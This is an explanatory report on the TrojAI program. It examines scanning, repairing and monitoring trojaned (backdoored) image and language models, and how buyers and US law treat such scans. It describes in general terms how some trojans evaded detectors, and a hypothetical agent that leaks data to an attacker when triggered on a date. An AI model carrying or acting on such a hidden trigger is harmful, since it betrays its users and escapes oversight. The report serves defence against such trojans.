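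The same experiment on question-answering models from August 2023 was more encouraging. The median entry's AUC fell by less than 0.05, even though most of the weaker trojans scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on a measure where the official test had required at least 0.75. A buyer can't dismiss such trojans as failures, because an unreliable trojan may be enough for an attacker if many people use the model or the trigger can appear many times.

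Detectors can also do badly on models that seem very similar to those they were built for. The evaluators ran entries from the second, third and fourth image-classification rounds on one another's models, all of which classified synthetic traffic signs. Reese and colleagues report that the University of California San Diego team's third-round entries did well on their own round but poorly on the other two. Some of Purdue's fourth-round entries also did well on the second round and reasonably well on the third, so later detectors could be more general. Even so, "image classifiers" is too broad a description of the models a detector works on to use in an acceptance test.

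A usable claim would be much narrower, for example that a detector misses at most 5% of trojans in BERT-based sentiment classifiers when the trigger is a single word that works at least 95% of the time. NIST likewise warns that leaderboard scores apply only to the data set tested and don't measure a detector's general quality.

### Access, time and retesting

TrojAI's detectors received each model as a file. A customer who uses a model through a vendor's online service has no file to scan. BAIT can work with token probabilities if the service returns them, but weight analysis and any search that uses the network's gradients need the weights.

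The vendor could run the scan instead, but the buyer would have to trust that the vendor scanned the same model that answers the buyer's queries. The vendor can also replace that model at any time. An acceptance test makes the most sense for a file that the buyer holds and can keep unchanged.

Scanning time is less of an obstacle for a buyer than it was for the competitors. NIST's *System Architecture* lists a limit of 36 hours for a whole test set, on one Nvidia A100 processor with 40 gigabytes of memory. A buyer with one important model could spend all 36 hours on it. Memory may be the tighter limit. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek's R1 takes up 671 gigabytes, so a scanner would need at least 17 of these processors just to load it.

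Measuring a detector's error rates takes far longer than scanning one model. At an hour per model, one machine would need 25 days to scan 299 clean and 299 trojaned models. Someone would also have to make those models, which is a serious obstacle for large language models. TrojAI's evaluators produced only 194 large language models in the whole program.

The buyer also needs a rule for scans that crash or run out of time. In TrojAI, NIST entered a score of 0.5 when a detector gave no answer, which did little harm in a competition. In an acceptance test with a threshold above 0.5, the same rule would pass any model whose scan failed. It would be safer to treat an unfinished scan as no result and withhold acceptance until another scan succeeds.

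A pass applies only to the version the buyer scanned, since every update changes the weights and could introduce a trojan. From its ninth round, TrojAI required detectors to have a "configure" mode, in which they relearn their settings from a new set of reference models. NIST hoped that users would eventually need to supply only examples of the kind of model they wanted to scan. This would make a detector easier to keep up to date, but a reconfigured detector is in effect a new one, and the buyer would have to measure its error rates again.

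Frequent scans also produce more false alarms. Suppose a clean model is scanned after each monthly update, and each scan has an independent 10% chance of flagging it. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it is 11%. The real chance would probably be lower, because successive versions of a model are similar and a detector is likely to give them similar scores.

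Unlimited resubmission creates the opposite risk, because a dishonest vendor could keep altering a rejected trojaned model until it passes.

### Rejecting a model because of its score

A hard gate rejects every model that scores above the threshold. One argument for it is that a scan is cheap compared with most AI contracts, at least once someone has paid for the reference models and measured the error rates. A buyer who has the weights can also run the scan without the vendor's help. A fixed rule treats all vendors alike, and an official under pressure to meet a deadline can't quietly ignore the result.

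An acceptance test would also catch careless attacks. TrojAI's detectors did well on many trojans with fixed patches, words or responses, which an attacker could plant by following published instructions.

More skilled attackers would have to work harder and might have to accept a less reliable trojan, as in the attempts to evade DBS. But the loss of reliability isn't always large, since the trojan with a paraphrased response evaded BAIT and still worked about half the time.

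The main argument against a pass-or-fail test is that a pass can create false confidence. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that misses are "always possible", and the buyer cannot notice them.

Suppose half of the ten trojaned models in the first example have a kind of trojan the detector can't recognize, so it flags them no more often than clean models. On average it now catches five of the ten and passes the other five. The total number of flags falls only from 108 to 104, so the agency couldn't tell from the results that its detector had become much less useful. If officials had dropped other checks because they trusted the scan, the agency could be worse off than if it had never used the scan.

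The other problem is that good models get rejected. Reese and colleagues note that discarding a valuable model was often impractical even when it did contain a trojan, which is partly why the program took up repair. Discarding a model is even harder to justify when more than nine in ten flags are false. A vendor who loses a contract over a score can reasonably ask for evidence, but weight analysis doesn't produce a trigger that would demonstrate the trojan.

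### Using the scan to prompt an investigation

Alternatively, the buyer can treat a flag as a reason to look further. Reese and colleagues suggest a similar approach for trojan defences in general, combining less accurate methods that need few resources with more accurate ones that need more. Scanner B would suit the first step because it could clear 80% of the clean models without missing a trojan. The buyer would then examine only the models it flags.

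Suppose it costs $20,000 to investigate each flagged model. Suppose also that the investigation confirms eight of the nine trojaned models that the lenient threshold caught, and wrongly identifies 2% of the clean ones as trojaned. With the costs above, the totals compare as follows.

| Trojaned models | Best hard gate | Lenient scan, then investigation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in 1,000 | $30 million | $23 million |
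| 10 in 10,000 | $60 million | $44 million |

The investigation saves money in both cases because it clears nearly all the good models that were flagged. But this depends on how well it recognizes real trojans. If it confirmed only four of the nine, six trojaned models would get through in the first case, and the total would rise to about $63 million, twice the cost of the hard gate.

How well an investigation works depends on the kind of model. For an image classifier, a tester can check whether a recovered patch changes the model's answers on new images. This gives the vendor something to examine, although the patch might exploit a natural trojan rather than a planted one. For a language model whose trigger is a topic or a date, a scanner may provide only a vague lead, and failing to confirm a trojan is then weak evidence that the model is clean.

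Another option is to run a second detector on the flagged models. If two detectors each missed 10% of trojans independently, only 1% would get past both. Real detectors are probably less independent. Reese and colleagues compared the scores of the better entries in each of the first nine rounds and found average correlations between 0.68 and 0.87. Much of this agreement must come from both detectors being right, and many of the entries came from the same teams, so the figures don't show how often different methods make the same mistake.

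The evaluators also tested whether combining detectors improved the results, using two statistical methods to merge the scores of five to 20 entries in each of these rounds. On the holdout models, both combinations had a lower cross-entropy than the best single entry in four rounds, but both did worse in four others. In the September 2021 question-answering round, one combination's cross-entropy rose from 0.334 on the test models to 0.701 on the holdout models, slightly worse than answering 0.5 every time. The combination had probably been fitted too closely to the test models. A buyer who combines detectors therefore needs fresh models, known to be clean or trojaned, to measure the combination's error rates.

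For most purchases, the figures support investigating a flagged model rather than rejecting it automatically, especially if trojans are rare. Automatic rejection is easier to defend when the scan recovers a trigger that works on fresh inputs, or when missing a trojan would be so harmful that the buyer would rather reject many good models than risk it. Reese and colleagues also present the program's tools as an aid to securing AI systems, and recommend always using them with a risk assessment.

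An investigation also needs firm rules. When 99 of 108 flags are false, reviewers will come to expect false flags and may clear the next one without much thought. The buyer should decide beforehand who can clear a flagged model, what evidence they need, and what to do if the investigation is inconclusive. For example, the buyer could allow such models only where a trojan could do little damage.

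## Repair, provenance and the rules for buying models

A buyer who doubts a model can repair it by removing any trojan, or check who made it, what data they used, and whether anyone altered it before delivery. The buyer can also accept the model and monitor what it does. These measures are useful even for a model that has passed a scan, since a scanner can miss a trojan.

### The repair rounds of 2024

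NIST ran repair rounds for image classifiers in June 2024 and for large language models in October. The evaluators again trained both clean and trojaned models. Each team's software received a model, sometimes with a little example data, and returned a repaired version, which could include a filter to inspect or change inputs while the model was running. The software did not have to decide whether the model was trojaned. NIST then tested the result on ordinary inputs and on inputs with the trigger.

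The score, called fidelity, is the fraction of the trojan's success that the repair removes, multiplied by the fraction of accuracy that it keeps:

fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) / attack success before × accuracy after / accuracy before

Suppose that before the repair a trojan works on 90% of inputs containing the trigger, and afterwards on 18%, while the model's accuracy falls from 96% to 84%. The repair has removed 0.72/0.90, or 80%, of the trojan's success and kept 0.84/0.96, or 87.5%, of the accuracy. The repair's fidelity is 0.80 × 0.875 = 0.70.

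Very different repairs can have the same fidelity. A repair that halves the trojan's success rate without reducing accuracy scores 0.5, though the attacker's trojan still works fairly often. A repair that removes the trojan completely but halves the accuracy also scores 0.5, and the buyer is left with a model that is probably useless.

A clean model has no trojan to remove, so NIST set the first fraction to 1 and scored only how much accuracy the model kept. For language models, NIST measured accuracy with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four answers per question.

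### What a fidelity of 0.52 means

The best language-model entry that Reese and colleagues list left the trojans working on 66% of inputs with the trigger. Its fidelity of 0.52 could be misread as meaning that it removed about half of the trojans' effect.

| Entry | Attack success after repair | Exam score of clean models after repair | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best entry | 66% | 58% | 0.52 |
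| SRI | 59% | 51% | 0.51 |
| trojai-example | 76% | 59% | 0.45 |
| Perspecta and Indiana University Bloomington | 76% | 55% | 0.42 |
| SRI and Stony Brook | 41% | 25% | 0.30 |
| PL-GIFT | 58% | 23% | 0.22 |

Much of each score came from the clean models. The best entry's average exam scores were 57.94% on trojaned models, 57.61% on clean ones and 57.80% overall, which implies that about 57% of the models were trojaned. Each of the remaining 43% would score 1 if left unchanged, so a program that returned every model unchanged would have a fidelity of about 0.43. That is better than three of the six entries in the table and 0.09 below the best.

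The final report does not list the attack success rate before repair, but assuming a rate of about 80% reproduces the top three scores in the table to within 0.01. If that estimate is right, the top-scoring entry cut the attack success rate by only about a sixth. SRI and Stony Brook's entry cut it the most, but left the models with an exam score of 25%, no better than random guessing.

### Ways to repair a model

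Most repair methods change the model's weights. If a scanner has recovered the trigger, the buyer can delete the neurons that respond to it, or train the model to give correct answers when the trigger is present. If the trigger is unknown, the buyer needs a method that works without it, and the performers developed several.

- **Selective Amnesia (SEAM)**, from the Peraton and Indiana University Bloomington team, makes the model forget everything and then relearn its job. It first trains the model on clean examples with random labels, which destroys both the ordinary skill and the trojan. It then trains the model on a small set of correctly labeled examples. The ordinary skill returns, but nothing in those examples teaches the trojan again.
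- **ETF-FT**, from the University of California San Diego, relies on a symmetry in well-trained classifiers. Each class has a direction in the last layer, and long training tends to spread these directions evenly, so that three classes end up 120 degrees apart. The team found that trojans disturb this pattern. ETF-FT replaces the last layer with an evenly spaced one, freezes it, and retrains the rest of the network on a few clean examples.
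- **MergeGuard**, from the same university, makes some of the network's layers simpler and merges them, which removes capacity that a trojan might occupy.
- **Tele-LoRA**, from SRI, is for language models. A small network observes the model's activations on harmless sentences and predicts a set of weight changes that should suppress a trojan. It learns to do this from language models with known trojans.

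Other methods leave the weights unchanged and deal with the inputs. Boston University's team blurred images, because patches often have sharp edges that blurring removes. SRI's PSMA compares the network's activations on each new input with those on a set of reference images. It can then reject a suspicious input or correct the activations so that the model gives the right answer.

Repair worked much better on image classifiers than on language models. Reese and colleagues give these results for the June 2024 round:

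| Method | Attack success after repair | Accuracy, trojaned models | Accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting weights (pruning) | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| PSMA, rejecting inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| PSMA, correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

The last fidelity appears as 0.94 elsewhere in the final report, but either figure is impressive. However, PSMA had learned from 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them with known trojans, and it used 300 reference images. In a separate test, SRI's team replaced the reference images with ones from outside the model's domain. Attack success rose from 18% to 29%, and accuracy on clean models fell from 97% to 91%. A buyer with a single unusual model would lack the reference models and might also lack suitable images.

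### Why repair can damage a clean model

A blind repair method changes a model whether or not it contains a trojan. The model also uses the changed weights to process ordinary inputs, which is why pruning left clean image classifiers only 51% accurate. Retraining can restore some of the lost accuracy, but the buyer usually has far fewer examples than the developer had. If a model learned rare road signs from thousands of pictures and the buyer has only three pictures of each sign, the repaired model will probably recognize them less well.

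This makes it unattractive to repair every model as a precaution. If 10 of 1,000 models are trojaned, the agency would risk damaging 990 good ones. Repairing only the models a scanner flags would spare most of the good ones, but it would leave in place any trojans the scanner missed.

A repaired model also needs to be tested again for accuracy and for any remaining trojan. The second scan may be less reliable than the first, because an incomplete repair can leave a weaker trojan, which some detectors for language models had trouble detecting. Reese and colleagues conclude that removing trojans completely is still an unsolved problem and that defenders cannot be certain a repaired model is clean.

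### Removing a trojan without detecting it

Cryptographers showed in 2022 that an attacker can plant, in certain models, trojans that no practical test could detect. In some cases it is possible to prove that a repair works even against these trojans. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares repairing a model without first detecting a trojan to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see if they are there and does no harm if they aren't.

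Their simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. Suppose the program keeps only the last two digits of each result, and a user wants to know 37 + 45. The program might be wrong about this particular sum, so the user never asks for it. Instead, the user picks a random number, say 20, and asks for three other results:

1. 37 + 20 = 57
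2. 45 − 20 = 25
3. 57 + 25 = 82

The random number cancels out, leaving the answer to the original question. The chance that at least one of the three results is wrong is 1 − 0.85³, or 39%. The user repeats the process with new random numbers and takes the most common answer. After 101 repetitions, the chance that most of the answers are wrong is about 1%.

The same approach can defeat a trojan. The attacker has made the model fail on certain inputs, but the user asks only about random ones, where the model is usually right. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that adding a little noise to an input is not enough, because the attacker can corrupt the model's answers on everything close to that input.

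This works only for tasks whose structure lets the random parts cancel out. Goldwasser and colleagues prove their results for tasks whose correct answers come close to a linear or polynomial formula, or to certain yes-or-no functions, including shallow decision trees. These assumptions are about the task, not the vendor, so a dishonest vendor can't violate them. In a related result, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) shows that for decision trees of moderate size, when all inputs are equally likely, defending against a trojan takes less computation than learning the task from scratch.

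A model that scores tax returns from a few figures might meet such conditions, but one that recognizes tanks probably could not, because nobody knows how to combine a model's answers about random photographs into an answer about a particular one. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models. It requires only the model's answers, so a customer who reaches a model through a vendor's online service could use it, though each answer might take many queries.

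### Checking where a model came from

Provenance checks examine a model's history rather than its contents. The simplest is a digital signature. The developer computes a short fingerprint of the weights file and signs it with a secret key. The buyer then uses the matching public key to confirm that the file is the one the developer signed. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so the check fails.

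A signature would catch any trojan added after signing, whatever its trigger, including triggers that scanners tend to miss, such as a topic or a date. A buyer who insists on the original developer's signature would also reject a tampered copy uploaded under a similar name, provided the buyer got the public key from a trustworthy source. The signature does not protect against a trojan already in the weights when the developer signed them.

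Records of the training data can help with some of those earlier trojans. A few hundred poisoned web pages could plant a trojan too subtle for a scanner to find. If researchers later discover that the pages were poisoned, a buyer with good records can check whether the model was trained on them. The buyer can also search the records for poisoned examples, though a dishonest vendor can leave those out.

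The third kind of record shows who has handled the model and what they changed. Reese and colleagues warn that insiders can poison data or insert a trojan more easily than outsiders can. A log of every change would make tampering riskier for insiders and show a buyer which versions to distrust. It would also improve the scan, because weight analysis is more accurate when the buyer knows which public model the vendor started from and can subtract its weights.

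### Monitoring a model in use

A monitor can catch a trojan when it acts, whereas a scan has to find it beforehand. This helps when the trigger is hard to guess. For example, a scanner that looks for suspicious phrases would probably miss an agent that starts sending data to an attacker on a certain date, but a monitor that checks every outgoing connection could block the first attempt.

A monitor can also look for the trigger in the model's inputs. The Peraton team's DUBIOUS and DBMAP methods make small changes to clean inputs and record how much the model's outputs vary. Once the model is in use, they do the same to each new input and reject it if the outputs vary in an unusual way. They work better when the buyer can guess the kind of trigger, such as a colour filter rather than a patch.

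Another option is to monitor a language model's internal activations. The evaluators trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to detect from the activations whether a trojan was active in the April 2024 language models. The average AUC was 0.935, with 0.998 for trojans that responded right after the trigger and 0.865 for those that could respond anywhere later in the text. However, the probes learned from examples that contained the real trigger, and a buyer with such examples would already have found the trojan.

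Monitoring is weakest when a trojan's first activation does serious harm or leaves no sign. If a trigger patch makes a surveillance model overlook a truck, the log will show no truck. The buyer would need a second source to catch the error, such as another vendor's model or a person who checks a sample of the images.

Reese and colleagues suggest combining monitoring with repair. A filter that takes little compute would reject suspicious inputs while the model runs, and engineers would later use those inputs to correct the model.

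### What US law requires of defense and intelligence buyers

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the Department of Defense to write security rules for the AI it uses and buys. Congressional researchers and outside lawyers describe the act's main AI security provisions as listing risks that the rules must address, but they describe no requirement to scan models for trojans.

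- **Section 1512** requires a security policy for all of the department's AI. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that the policy must address data poisoning, jailbreaks and unauthorized access, among other risks. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, a summary in a database of AI laws, the policy was due within 180 days, or by mid-June 2026, and a report on threats and protective measures by 31 August.
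- **Section 1513** requires a security framework for AI that the department acquires. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that the department must add the framework, once it exists, to its contract rules and to the certification program for its contractors' cybersecurity.
- **Section 1533** sets up a team to assess AI models. It has to assess the department's major AI systems by 2028, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533*.
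- **Section 6601** tells the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states, as Lawfare reports.
- **Section 6602** covers the intelligence agencies. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) describes testing standards for common uses such as translation and object detection, along with model contract terms.

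Section 1513 comes closest to an acceptance test, because its standards will become conditions of defense contracts. ARI, an advocacy group that campaigned for the section, says the framework will cover supply-chain risks, adversarial tampering and the evaluation of commercial platforms, among other subjects. A trojan scan would fit under any of these. But the department must also weigh the costs of each requirement against its benefits, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*. A scan would be hard to justify on those terms if nobody had measured its error rates on the model being scanned.

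The intelligence agencies' testing standards must cover qualities such as safety and trustworthiness, which are broad enough to include a trojan scan but don't require one. The contract terms may matter more, because they are supposed to cover rights in technical data and data sets. An agency needs the weights to scan a model, and it needs a right to see the records to check the training data.

The next year's defense act was not yet law in early December 2026. By mid-October, the House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

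An agency that wants a trojan scan before these rules are complete can write one into its own contract. The contract would need to require the vendor to deliver the weights and some clean examples, and to set the threshold for flagging a model in advance. It should also specify what happens to a flagged model, including who pays for the investigation and whether the vendor may submit a repaired version.

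### Excluding models by country of origin

Some lawmakers would rather exclude certain models than rely on tests. Senator Tom Cotton wrote to the Commerce Department asking it to bar agencies and contractors from using Chinese models, according to Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*. Cotton argued that open-weight Chinese models may contain backdoors and that "auditing produces limited assurances". The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill covered by MeriTalk, would stop agencies from buying AI from companies tied to foreign adversaries without first getting approval. The fiscal 2026 defense act already directs the Pentagon to exclude some AI that it considers a security risk, according to GovCIO Media's *NDAA Ushers in Procurement Reforms to Break Pentagon Stovepipes*.

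In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The report found that these models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. It compares them to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and Congress later had to spend $5 billion to replace.

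The committees recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, but also evaluating them systematically, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). They also want a standard for where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", which would list the components of an AI product.

Unlike a scan, a ban works even against trojans that no one can detect, and it doesn't require the agency to build hundreds of test models. But it addresses only one possible attacker. Anyone can publish poisoned web pages that an American developer then uses for training, and an insider can tamper with a model in any country. Cotton describes trojans in Chinese models as a possibility in his letter, and no one has yet confirmed a trojan in a model that people were using.

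A ban is also hard to enforce without good provenance records. The House committees note that a developer can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without saying where it came from. An agency could therefore buy an American product that contains a Chinese model. A ban would also limit agencies' choices, since the committees found that no American open-weight model matches what Chinese developers offer for the money.

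A buyer can instead use a model's origin to decide how strictly to test it. An agency that thinks a foreign government is more likely to have tampered with a model has reason to set a lower threshold for flagging it and to investigate it more thoroughly. The think tank CNAS (2026) recommends that the Commerce Department publish a security risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release, and set out good testing practices for cloud companies that host models from untrusted developers. Three days would be enough to run an existing scanner on most models, but not to train the reference models that would show how far to trust the result.

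### The program's recommendations and their uptake

Reese and colleagues recommend that organizations have a dedicated "AI Red Team", which would attack models to find their weaknesses, or a certification body to test models before anyone deploys them in critical systems. They also advise using several layers of safeguards rather than relying on one, including careful data sourcing, provenance checks, input and output filters, ordinary cybersecurity and continuous monitoring. Finally, they recommend investing in research on new defences.

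A certification body would make scanning more economical, because it could build the test models once for many agencies. It could also keep them secret, as NIST did, so that vendors couldn't tune their products to pass. But a widely used test would give attackers a fixed target to study.

Such a body would have to explain its findings to vendors, and the evaluators took a first step toward this with a tool called FEUD. A trigger recovered from an image classifier often looks like a smear of colour. FEUD uses one AI model to describe the smear in words and another to redraw it as a recognizable picture. In a 2024 competition, 100 people tried to identify the resulting pictures from a list of eight options. They recognized a clownfish 92% of the time and a fork 85%, but a wood-grain texture only 5%, which is worse than guessing. FEUD had the second-highest average among the competitors.

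There is little sign so far that buyers have adopted the program's tools. The final report's section on commercial and governmental impact covers the damage trojans could do and the defences organizations need, but it names no agency or company that scans models with a TrojAI detector. Reese and colleagues do say that researchers around the world have used the program's data sets, and that other programs at IARPA and at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, plan to continue the work.

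The gaps they list for that work cover much of what agencies now buy, including language models with more than seven billion parameters, reasoning models, speech and audio models, and agents that act on a user's behalf.
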